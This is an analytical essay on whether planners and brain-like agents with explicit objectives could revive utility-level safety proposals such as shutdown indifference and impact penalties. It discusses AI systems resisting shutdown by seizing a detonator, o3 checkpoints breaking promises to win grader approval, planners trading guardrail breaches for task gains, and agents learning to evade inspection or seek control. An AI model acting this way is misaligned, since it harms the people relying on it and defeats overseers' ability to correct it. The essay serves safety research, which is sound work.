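# AI designs with an explicit objective, and the utility-function safety proposals they could make usable again

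## What utility-level proposals require and why trained networks do not supply it

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists use such functions to describe people who choose consistently. Early AI safety research, from about 2010, instead studied artificial agents that contain a utility function and choose actions to maximize its expected value. If such an agent would behave dangerously, the natural remedy is to change the function or the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on it. A utility-level proposal is a safety measure that makes this kind of change.

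Most utility-function safety proposals fell out of use once trained neural networks became the main line of AI, because a trained network has no explicit utility function that an engineer can edit. Some designs would have one again. A planner can use a learned world model to predict what each action leads to, then search for the sequence of actions that scores lowest on a written cost function (a utility function with the sign reversed). A brain-like agent can run on drives that its designers code by hand. A verifier can check plans against a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. People often confuse two reasons an old proposal may have failed. A new architecture can help if the proposal only lacked a utility function to work on, but not if it was flawed even for the idealised agent its inventors had in mind.

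### The agent that the proposals assume

The classical agent has a set of available actions. For each action a it holds a probability P(o | a) for every outcome o that might follow, and it weights the utility of each outcome by that probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The agent takes the action a with the largest EU(a), the expected value of the utility function U given a. The probabilities come from the agent's model of the world, and U measures how good each outcome would be. An engineer can replace the model or U without changing the other, and the proposals rely on that separation.

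Suppose a warehouse robot can deliver 10 crates a shift by the short aisle or 8 by the long one, and staff can press a stop button mid-shift. If its utility U is the number of crates delivered and nobody presses the button, the short aisle scores higher, so the robot takes it.

The rule gives no weight to anything that U leaves out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that must win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. The rule can also give the agent a reason to keep itself running. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They assume that rational agents have default incentives to resist such interventions. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with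 a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI with its own aims would then have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which would be only a slight extra difficulty for a very intelligent AI.

A utility-level proposal changes either U or the word "maximises". The main ones are these:

- **Indifference to shutdown** adds a compensating term to U, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button.
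- **Impact penalties** subtract from U a measure of how much the agent changes its surroundings.
- **Quantilizers** keep U and drop the maximising: the agent picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a set of ordinary actions.
- **Uncertainty about the objective** replaces the single U with a spread of candidate functions, and the agent treats human behaviour as evidence about which one is right.
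- **Protection of the objective from tampering** makes the agent score any plan that would alter U by the U it holds now.

All five proposals presuppose an objective module, a separable part of the system that scores outcomes and whose scores decide what the system does. Some also need more than a ranking of outcomes, because a penalty has to be in the same units as the score it reduces. A penalty of 3 is meaningful if U counts crates, but not if only the ranking is known, because infinitely many functions produce the same ranking.

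### What reward leaves behind in a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that improves a score. In reinforcement learning, that score is reward. The system tries actions, code or a human rater scores the results, and the update makes well-scored actions more likely in similar situations. Training usually produces a policy, a network that maps situations directly to actions. The code that computed the reward is not used when the policy runs, and no step in the program is designed to compute P(o | a), look up U(o) or compare the sums. A network might have learned to do something similar internally, but if so, nobody knows where in the weights it does this.

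A designer could instead use the edited function, U plus the indifference term, as the reward in training, but this would give up most of the proposal's appeal. The argument for an indifference term concerns an agent that maximises the edited function. It does not establish how a network that scored well on that function during training will behave in situations unlike the training data. Quantilizers face the same difficulty, and a reply under a post in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls how to train one an open problem. Some of the people who built these proposals came to doubt the whole approach. Alex Turner, who had worked on an impact penalty, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that objective maximisation seemed to him an unnatural way to get the alignment properties one wants.

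In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal itself as their main aim. He also distinguishes reward from a utility function, which expresses how good outcomes are relative to one another. Reward instead updates the network and, in his phrase, "chisels cognitive grooves" into it. His example is a person who trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen whatever computations led to the trash going in, such as a tendency to grab trash near the centre of the visual field. Because they have not strengthened any thought about the button, the agent has no existing motive to seize it when it later works out what the button does.

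Turner argues that training for high reward need not produce systems that pursue reward, because training selects just as hard for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as getting reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm ends up with the optimal policy for its reward function, but their conditions fail in practice. They tend to require that the agent try every action at least once, and an agent that did so would quickly destroy itself.

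The essay started a long debate, and its claim is narrower than its title suggests. A note that Turner added in September 2023 limits it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't search through predicted futures. The writer gwern argued against him that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad. Distinguishing the training algorithm from the policy it produces resolves part of the disagreement. The algorithm does push towards reward, but whether the policy does so may differ from network to network. Turner's argument doesn't cover systems that search at run time for the actions with the highest predicted reward, where the reward function is an objective in the full classical sense.

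*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, directly tests the forecast for language models. It used intermediate checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents. One copy was taught to believe that the grader, the automated process that scores outputs, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other was taught the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task in which they had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or finish the job. For a late checkpoint, the copy taught that the grader rewards finishing the task broke the promise in 87% of runs, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier checkpoint,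 the rates were 40% and 24%.

That counts against Turner's forecast, at least for these checkpoints. It isn't decisive, because the method deliberately does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks the grader's approval for some further end, and the claims hold only for the mostly coding-based tasks in the tests. Turner's point about what reward is still stands, and that point is the one that matters for installing a utility-level proposal. The o3 checkpoints changed their behaviour because of a belief about a grader. That belief was held somewhere in the weights, and the experimenters could change it only by training the model further on a corpus of invented documents. A designer who wanted to add an indifference term would therefore still have no explicit utility value to add it to.

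### Utility functions fitted to a model's answers

One line of research seems to contradict all this, because it reports utility functions inside language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from "You receive a kayak" to a fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. Each model had to answer A or B, and the experimenters swapped the order of the options to cancel out position effects. To the answers they fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) and predicts the probability of choosing x over y as

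P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The further apart the averages lie, relative to the noise, the more reliable the choice.

Utility functions fit the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x), and the utility of a gamble came closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. On open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Linear probes, which are simple readouts trained on a network's internal activations, could predict the fitted utilities. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and larger models more strongly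 disfavoured futures in which their strong preferences had been reversed.

A utility function can summarise many of a model's choices, but an analyst computed its 500 means and variances after the model had made them. Economists fit utility functions to shoppers too, and editing the fitted function wouldn't change what a shopper buys. The probes tie the function somewhat more closely to the network's internals, since they show that the activations carry information about the ranking, but they don't show that the network uses this information when it acts.

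The paper's own method of "utility control" supports this point, because it is ordinary training on examples of the desired answers and does not locate and rewrite a utility. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to match the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A classical agent would always pick its highest-utility option, but this model did so in 36.6% of the open-ended questions before fine-tuning and 30.0% afterwards.

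Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's fitted preferences motivate it to try harder. They fitted utilities for seven models, and the fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the entry won, and varied whether the outcome ranked high or low for that model. Blind judges, which were also language models, preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time, so extra effort could improve the entries and the judges could detect it.

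This null result covers only the quality of written work, and does not show that the preferences are an artefact of the questionnaire. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they had chosen, and still found that the coherence and strength of preferences rise with capability. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and they avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty describe a model's later actions substantially better than the preferences it states. These preferences are stable dispositions to choose, and they are useful for predicting a model. To install an impact penalty, however, an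 engineer needs a quantity that the system reads before it acts, so that subtracting the penalty from it changes what the system does.

The numbers elicited from language models may also be too inconsistent to form a utility function. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models how much a person would pay for various items, and checked whether the difference between two prices matched the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. They concluded that no single utility function could accurately summarise the answers. Because they tested models' estimates of someone else's preferences, their finding suggests only that models' own preferences might be inconsistent too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that tests of this kind are diagnostics of a trained system and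 do not show that it has a stable utility function, which seems the right way to read the whole literature.

### Five questions to put to a design

The difficulties with trained networks turn into questions that one can ask of any architecture.

1. *Can one point to the objective?* There has to be some identifiable code or component that holds it, or an edit has no address.
2. *Does it choose actions when the system runs, or did it only shape training?* An edit to a function that the running system never reads changes nothing until someone trains the system again.
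3. *Do its inputs have known meanings?* A penalty on blocking an aisle requires an input that stands for a blocked aisle.
4. *Can learned parts override it?* If another component can act without consulting the objective, or can reweight it, then the edit governs only some of the behaviour.
5. *Can learning, or the agent itself, alter it?* An edit that holds on the first day may be gone a month later.

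Three designs give quite different answers.

| Question | Language model trained with reinforcement learning | Policy trained inside a world model | Planner that minimises a written cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one point to it? | Only to the reward code used in training | Only to the reward used in training | Yes |
| Does it choose actions at run time? | No | No | Yes |
| Do its inputs have known meanings? | For the reward code, often; inside the model, only in part | Often not, where the reward reads a learned state | Depends on the world model |
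| Can learned parts override it? | Learned parts do all the choosing | The policy acts alone | Possibly |
| Can learning or the agent alter it? | Further training changes the model's dispositions | Further training changes the policy | Depends on the design |

The middle column is the most likely to mislead, because from outside the system looks like a planner. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), separates two uses of a world model. In planning with a model, the system queries its predictions at run time to compare candidate sequences of actions. In learning from imagination, the world model generates trajectories that train a policy. The policy may never query the model after training, though it can keep biases from the imagined experience. Two warehouse robots could share the same world model and crate-counting function, yet one could plan with the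 model while the other runs a policy trained on its imagined trajectories. If staff change the function overnight, the planner may take another aisle in the morning, but the robot with the trained policy will drive as before.

The first two questions have good answers for the planner, but the others remain open. Many world models represent a situation as a latent state, which is a learned vector of numbers. According to the same survey, the physical content of that vector may not be directly visible. A designer can write "stay a metre away from people" as a cost term, but some part of the system has to extract the distance from the vector, and that part is usually learned too. World models that predict which regions of space will be occupied make the geometry more explicit, but they depend on detection and tracking.

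Learned components could override the objective even in a design built around a fixed cost. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* summarises Yann LeCun's proposed architecture, in which a hard-wired function that training cannot change maps world states to a cost, and an actor searches for the plan with the lowest total. The architecture also lets the system distil its plans into a policy network for speed, and it includes a configurator, a learned component that adjusts the cost from task to task. The summary expresses doubt that the modules will stay cleanly separated, particularly if the whole system is trained end to end, since the world model or the configurator might then begin to learn policies of its own.

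Whether a system's objective can be altered depends largely on whether the system keeps learning after deployment. *Two notions of a goal* observes that an agent with a training cut-off continues to choose actions after deployment, but its dispositions are no longer being shaped, whereas in a continual learner both processes continue. Further learning cannot alter a planner's frozen cost, but the planner's own actions might. If the cost is stored in a file on a disk that the robot's actions can reach, the planner can consider plans that rewrite the file.

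## Writing guardrail costs for a world-model planner

The best-known design for a planner with a written cost comes from Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The paper divides an agent into modules and represents its motives with a cost function, part of which the designers write by hand. Some of the hand-written terms would be guardrail costs, which are fixed and penalise or forbid unsafe predicted states. The paper sets out a vision, and it gives far more space to training the world model than to the content of the cost function.

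### From a camera image to an action

A *perception* module turns camera images and other sensor readings into a latent state s[0]. The *world model* predicts the next state from a state and an action, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). It can repeat this step to predict the consequences of a sequence of actions. Because the world is only partly predictable, LeCun wants the model to produce several plausible futures for the same sequence.

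The *cost* module turns a state into a single number, which LeCun calls energy and explains as the agent's discomfort. One part of it, the *intrinsic cost*, contains the hand-written drives. The other part, the *critic*, is a trained network that forecasts how much intrinsic cost will follow from a state. Each part is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ · ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ · TCⱼ(s)

The ICᵢ are the hand-written terms, the TCⱼ (for "trainable cost") are the learned ones, and u and v are weights. A *configurator* sets those weights for the task and also adjusts the other modules. An *actor* searches for the actions with the lowest total cost, and a *short-term memory* stores states with their costs.

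Suppose a robot has to carry a crate across a warehouse. The actor proposes a sequence of movements, the world model predicts the states they lead to, and the cost module sums C(s[t]) over those states. The actor then revises the sequence to lower the total, by following the gradient of the cost or by trying many candidates. The robot carries out the first movement, observes the result and repeats the search. Engineers call this model-predictive control, and the use of forward models in control goes back to the 1950s. LeCun's version differs in that the world model and much of the cost are learned. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) points out that such a world model can transfer to new tasks without retraining.

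The planner looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so a harm beyond that horizon can affect the plan only if the critic predicts it. For example, if the robot parks a pallet in front of a fire door, nothing bad happens in the next ten seconds. To train the critic, the agent retrieves from memory a past state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error in its forecast of that cost. The memory can also hold states that the world model imagined, so the critic could learn about accidents that have never happened if the world model simulates them realistically.

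LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, closed to learning and to outside modification, because he fears an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. But in his formula the configurator sets the weights u on its terms. He suggests that the configurator should only set weights, since more complex modulation might make the basic drives, including the guardrail terms, hard to control. Even this is too permissive for a guardrail, because a weight of zero switches off an immutable term. A designer would have to fix the guardrail weights so that the configurator can't change them.

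Planning is also slow, and the agent has a single world model, so it can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore has it distil its plans into policies. A guardrail that the designers add later has no effect on a skill the agent has already distilled.

### How a task gain buys off a penalty

Separating the task from the guardrail, the planner's problem is to choose actions a[0], …, a[T−1] that minimise

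Σ [ task(s[t]) + w · g(s[t]) ], summed over the predicted states.

Here g is the guardrail cost and w converts it into the units of the task. In the warehouse robot example, the task cost is minus one for each crate delivered. Suppose g is the number of times the robot passes within a metre of a person and w is 5, so one close pass counts as much as five undelivered crates. The short aisle involves one close pass and the long aisle involves none.

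| Shift | Total cost, short aisle | Total cost, long aisle | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (10 crates or 8) | −10 + 5 = −5 | −8 | Long aisle |
| Busy (20 crates or 8) | −20 + 5 = −15 | −8 | Short aisle |

On the busy shift, the guardrail still works as written, but the planner breaches it because twelve extra crates outweigh a penalty of five. The planner accepts a breach whenever the extra task gain exceeds w times the extra breaches. If w is raised to 50, it will still accept one extra breach for a task gain above 50.

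Uncertainty weakens the penalty further. LeCun proposes that the planner minimise the average cost over the futures it samples, or a combination of average and variance. If the short aisle carries a 1% chance of a close pass, a weight of 5 adds an average of only 0.05 to its cost, which a gain of two crates easily outweighs. To deter the robot from a 1% risk on a normal shift, the weight w would have to exceed 200. Adding the variance to the cost would help, but a large enough gain could still outweigh the risk.

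A hard constraint removes this trade-off. The planner minimises the task cost alone, but only over action sequences for which g(s[t]) = 0 at every step, so no number of crates makes the short aisle acceptable. But there may be no such sequence. If someone is standing in the only doorway, the planner needs a fallback such as stopping, and the designers have to know that the fallback is safe. When the world model predicts several possible futures, almost every useful plan has some chance of a breach, so in practice the designers must also choose what probability of a breach to tolerate.

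In the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning, which *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) adopts, the agent maximises expected reward while keeping its expected cumulative safety cost below a threshold d. Ignoring the discount on later costs, a threshold of d = 0.1 close passes per shift lets the robot follow a plan with a 10% chance of one close pass or a plan with a 1% chance of ten, though a safety officer might well regard the second as worse. SafeDreamer, an earlier tested agent, combined a learned world model with an explicit safety cost. In both systems, someone has to supply a safety signal, separate from the reward, that identifies violations.

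### What existing planners minimise

LeCun's preferred kind of world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It learns to predict the learned representation of a missing or future piece of video and ignores details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder of this kind on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, with the arm's movements but no rewards or task labels. The result, V-JEPA 2-AC, controls a robot arm by planning towards a photograph of the goal. It chooses the actions that minimise

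E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g ‖₁,

where z is the encoded camera image, s the position of the gripper, P the predicted representation after T actions, z_g the encoded goal photograph, and ‖·‖₁ the sum of the absolute differences. To search, the planner samples 800 candidates, keeps the best, samples again around them and repeats this ten times, which takes about 16 seconds per action.

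The researchers tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. The figures are averages over the two laboratories.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move a held cup / box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
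| Pick and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

Planning against an explicit cost works on real hardware, at least for short tabletop tasks. The researchers helped the planner by providing two intermediate photographs for the pick-and-place tasks and by trying several camera positions until one worked. They report that prediction errors accumulate over longer plans and that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with length.

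V-JEPA 2-AC has no guardrail cost. Its only restriction is a limit of about 13 centimetres on each movement, which the researchers added because the model had seen few larger movements in training. Its cost formula also scores only the last predicted state, whereas LeCun's design adds up the cost of every state along the way. Swinging the arm close to someone's face would therefore add nothing to the cost if the arm ended in the right place. The goal photograph discourages some side effects by accident, since a glass knocked over in view of the camera makes the final picture less like the goal, but it offers no protection for a glass outside the frame.

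Later work has improved the planning but barely changed what the cost measures. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the encoder, the predictor, the training and the search method, and their best combination beat V-JEPA 2-AC. For the cost, they compared two ways of measuring distance to the goal. Their objective has two weighted terms, one for the image and one for the robot's own position, and they note that it could depend on all the intermediate states. A guardrail term would fit there without changing the search. They also say their method gives no theoretical guarantee that a plan is feasible.

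A distance-based cost would help a guardrail because it can't fall below zero, so an unsafe plan can improve on the best safe plan by at most that plan's remaining distance to the goal. If the best safe plan ends 40 units from the goal and any breach adds a penalty of 50, no unsafe plan can score better, and the penalty works like a hard constraint. The designers would have to choose the penalty again for each encoder, because the units are differences between learned features. They would also have to apply the full 50 to even a slight breach, or a slightly unsafe plan could still beat the best safe one.

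The need for better performance, however, pushes designers to put learned parts in the cost. Raw distance in a latent space is a poor guide when the way to the goal leads around a wall, because the search gets stuck where every small change looks worse. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the encoder so that the distance between two states approximates the cost of travelling from one to the other. In simulated tests, success rose from 55% to 71% in a two-room environment with small steps, and from 54% to 63% in mazes. They conclude that the learned values are inaccurate, and they expect the worst errors between distant states, which are sparse in the training data. This planner uses a learned critic as its cost. The formula is still one line of code, but what it measures depends on 2.2 million encoder weights,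 so an engineer who wants to change the agent's objective has to retrain the encoder.

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop systems of this type. Meanwhile, other groups have used constraints to add explicit safety rules to JEPA world models. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) kept such a model frozen and trained two others to translate its contents into physical terms. One predicts the robot's relative motion from the imagined latent states, and the other extracts unsafe geometry from the current image. A shield then checks the predicted motion against physical constraints, with a margin for error. It screens candidates during the search and then the final proposal. In closed-loop tests, the system reached success rates of 84.4%, 82.3% and 99.0%, with no observed violations.

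This is good evidence that a guardrail on a JEPA planner can work when the rule concerns physical geometry. The mathematical guarantee is narrower than the test results. It is probabilistic, covers a single plan carried out without replanning, and holds only at the boundaries between blocks of actions. It also assumes that the robot has a safe fallback at the start and that new situations are statistically interchangeable with those the researchers used to set the margin. Rearranging the shelves in a warehouse might break the last assumption.

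*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) pursues a similar probabilistic guarantee with a JEPA model trained directly on camera pixels. It also describes another way to attach a constraint, called a safety filter. The filter leaves the planner unchanged and alters its proposed action only as much as safety requires. Some filters work in the latent space and estimate the states from which failure is unavoidable. This helps with failures that are hard to write as a formula, but the filter is then a learned component too.

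All these methods require the latent state to contain the quantity that the rule refers to. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a failure called physical representation laziness, in which an encoder's representations are varied and look healthy but omit physical variables that planning needs. Supervising the encoder with physical measurements during training improved both prediction and planning, and produced a readout that a planner can use to follow explicit rules. A designer who wants a guardrail about distance to people should decide on it before training the encoder, because no later readout can recover what the encoder discarded.

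### What code would compute each guardrail

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists damage to the agent and violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints as examples of intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper adds many more, from overloaded joints to the pain of nearby humans, and he has also named "submission to humans" as a guardrail. People could write far more of some of these terms by hand than of others. A planner also needs each term's value for predicted states, which is harder to get than a sensor reading.

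| Guardrail | Code for the present state | What a predicted state requires |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive force on a joint | Compare a force sensor with a limit | A forecast of the force |
| Low battery | Read the charge | An estimate of the energy the plan will use |
| Closeness to fire or extreme heat | Read a thermometer | A learned detector of fire and its distance |
| Wielding a dangerous tool | A learned tool detector | The same, and a judgement of who is nearby |
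| A human in pain | A classifier trained on people's labels | The same classifier, applied to an imagined state |
| Submission to humans | A judge of whether the agent is obeying | The same judge, and a forecast of what people will want |

A few guardrails need no learned component. In V-JEPA 2-AC, each action is a change in the gripper's position, so the planned position is the current one plus the sum of the planned movements. A few lines of code could forbid the gripper to enter a marked zone, and the rule would apply exactly as written, provided the arm carries out its commands. It wouldn't keep the gripper away from a moving person, because the code doesn't track the person's position.

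Even the tool guardrail depends on context. A kitchen robot has to hold a knife, so a flat penalty on knives would make it useless. The designers want to penalise something closer to moving a knife quickly near a person, which requires detectors for the knife, the person, the knife's speed and the distance between them. For human pain, designers have no formula to start from, only examples that people have labelled.

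The designers would first have to decide what a cost for "submission to humans" measures. It might count the instructions that a predicted state leaves unfulfilled. For the critic, LeCun suggests a trained network that measures how far a state is from satisfying a condition, such as a nut being on a screw, and a similar network could judge whether a state satisfies an instruction. Someone would still have to specify whose instructions count and what happens when two people disagree. If the cost covers instructions that people have yet to give, the planner can lower it by influencing those instructions, for instance by making itself hard to reach. Such a guardrail is a learned model of a social relationship, and it is hard-wired only in the sense that nobody retrains it.

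### Byrnes's objection to the intrinsic cost

The drives that are easiest to code also give an AI reasons to seek control. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) discusses three that LeCun mentions: hunger, pain and curiosity. Hunger might be coded as a check of the battery charge. An AI that wants a full battery and realises that people might decline to recharge it has a reason to persuade them, or to reach a position where it can recharge itself without permission. The same reasoning applies to pain that people might inflict and to novelty that they might fail to provide. Byrnes thinks deleting the three terms would not be enough, because curiosity may be essential for learning and because useful aims, such as designing a better solar cell, also give the system a reason to gain control.

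LeCun's design is supposed to balance these drives with social ones, such as pleasure in human company and discomfort at human pain. Since C(s) is a weighted sum, the two groups trade off against each other as crates and close passes do. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect the social terms to win. Humans also have both kinds of drive, and sometimes advance their own interests at other people's expense.

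LeCun gives no procedure for writing the social terms, so Byrnes supplies a plausible one. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, whether someone is praising the robot and whether a human is in pain. The designers combine the ratings and train a network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, to predict the combined score. They then freeze the network and add it to the intrinsic cost. If the AI strapped people to beds and gave them heroin until they thanked it deliriously, the model might give that scene a nearly perfect score.

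Such a system has to generalise out of distribution twice. The score model, trained on frames that people had labelled, must score scenes unlike any of them, and the critic, trained on the intrinsic costs of past situations, must evaluate plans unlike any the agent has tried. The planner's search makes both errors worse. An AI that enjoys films of happy people might start editing its own films and discover that a certain texture drives the score far above anything a real face produces. Similarly, a search for the lowest cost among a very large number of possible plans will favour those whose cost the critic underestimates.

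One possible fix is to penalize unfamiliar plans. Byrnes finds the idea promising but can't turn it into a workable proposal, because the obvious versions would also stop the AI from learning new things or doing research. The 13-centimetre limit in V-JEPA 2-AC is a small working example, and it has little downside because that robot arm doesn't need to invent anything.

A commenter objected that in LeCun's design the intrinsic cost reads the latent state rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease the first generalisation problem but would make labelling harder. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the latent state may represent either aspect, and the people labelling it can't tell which. He also asked how an immutable cost can keep reading a latent state that changes as the world model learns.

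The force of the objection depends on what the machine can do. A robot arm that moves cups can't restrain anyone or edit a film, so a handful of geometric constraints may be enough. Byrnes is concerned with an AI that could do research at a human level, and he argues that nobody has written down an intrinsic cost for it that we have strong reasons to trust. He doesn't claim to have shown that none exists, and he works on the problem himself. He is also filling in LeCun's sketch, so LeCun could answer that he had a better score in mind, though he would then have to specify it.

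### Two replies

Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, accepts much of the criticism and proposes extra modules. One of them, an "Altruism Controller", would keep statistics on how much the social and self-interested terms usually contribute to plans in each context and at each level of planning. Saving power would normally dominate a plan for moving the robot's arm, but it would be suspicious if it dominated the plan for a whole day among people. If the balance was unusual, the controller would make the agent reconsider at a higher level or reconfigure its actor. Leventov adds that a mix of motives might be useful, since a completely obedient robot could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

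The controller would catch a plan in which self-interest visibly outweighs the social terms. It would miss Byrnes's main example, because the heroin plan gets its low cost from the social terms, so the robot would look unusually altruistic in that day's statistics. Leventov acknowledges that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it. He adds that if robots can tamper with themselves, the "immutable" intrinsic cost is no safer than the controller.

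He suggests addressing the generalisation problems with further critics, trained to judge whether a plan respects disciplines such as ethics, epistemology and psychology as humans practise them. He admits that humans disagree about these disciplines and that a network might not learn them from examples. Byrnes answered that he would have no idea what code to write even if one opinionated person settled every disagreement. That seems a fair reply, because the proposal is meant to fill in a cost function.

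Ivan Vendrov's *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* makes a different case for the design, based less on getting the cost right than on being able to see what the agent plans to do. The planner chooses an action because the world model predicted a particular low-cost future. Operators could read that prediction before the robot moves and reject any plan that contains a catastrophic state. Decoding the predicted state may be hard, but Vendrov thinks it is much easier than working out a policy network's goal from its activations.

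Byrnes, commenting on the essay, made the same comparison more gloomily, saying that understanding such a system looks extraordinarily hard and that other approaches are worse. He agrees that separating the modules helps. Even if the world model and the critic each consist of uninterpretable numbers, engineers know which is which, where each is stored and how each one learns, so they can intervene in ways that a single large network doesn't allow.

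Inspection needs the same translations from latent state to physical fact as a guardrail cost, so it doesn't avoid the readout problem. Its advantage is that the planner can't offset a veto by moving more crates. That advantage shrinks if the planner responds to each veto by submitting its next-best plan, because this selects for catastrophic plans that the inspector fails to recognise. A safer rule would stop the robot after a rejection and call a person. Vendrov expects a sufficiently powerful agent to learn to model and avoid the checks. He also expects the checks to become expensive, with each additional nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, say) costing about ten times as much, so safety would depend heavily on whether operators pay for them.

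### The five questions, put to LeCun's design

1. *Can one point to the objective?* Yes. The intrinsic cost is a module of its own, and in V-JEPA 2-AC the whole objective is one formula. Once a critic does much of the scoring, as in the planner of Destrade and colleagues, an engineer can point to the formula but can no longer read from it what the agent prefers.

2. *Does it choose actions when the system runs?* It does when the agent plans. It doesn't when the agent acts through a policy that it trained on earlier plans. Assran and colleagues suggest a less risky use of such a policy, which is to give the search a starting point. The planner would then still score the final actions with the cost.

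3. *Do its inputs have known meanings?* For the robot's own position, yes. For the surroundings, they have known meanings only through trained readouts, which JEPA-Shield has shown to work for physical geometry. Nobody has shown the same for human wellbeing or obedience.

4. *Can learned parts override it?* In LeCun's version they can. The configurator can set a guardrail's weight to zero, the critic can outvote it, and the world model can fail to predict the breach. One commenter on Vendrov's essay argued that an agent whose cost changes with every reconfiguration isn't a utility maximiser at all, and another replied that it still minimises an expected cost at each moment. For someone installing a safety term, both points matter: the term has to hold at every moment and survive every reconfiguration. Fixed weights and hard constraints would deal with the configurator and the critic, but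 not with a mistaken world model.

5. *Can learning or the agent alter it?* The designers can freeze the code of the intrinsic cost, but that doesn't freeze its meaning. *AdaJEPA*, for example, updates its world model between one plan and the next, using what the robot has just observed. If such updates also change how the latent state represents a person, a frozen readout of distance may start to give wrong answers although nobody has edited a line of it. Against deliberate tampering the design offers only LeCun's requirement that the cost be immutable, and he doesn't describe a mechanism that would enforce it.

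## Designing innate drives for a brain-like agent

LeCun's planner uses its hand-written cost each time it compares plans. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, studies agents that use hand-written terms mainly for training. The designers code a few innate drives, which are fixed reward terms, such as one for recharging a low battery. These drives train a critic, as in LeCun's design, but Byrnes's agents rely mostly on the critic to evaluate their options. Byrnes thinks the human brain works this way and that AI developers may eventually build systems that do too. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announces his January 2026 revision of a long series of posts, presents reward function design as a central unsolved problem.

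Nobody has yet built a general agent of this kind, and the account of the brain is a hypothesis. Byrnes presents the contents of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety, 6. Big picture of motivation* as his current beliefs, not as neuroscience consensus. Engineers could build an AI this way even if he is wrong about people, but the evidence from rats and humans would then be less relevant to that AI.

### How a thought becomes an action

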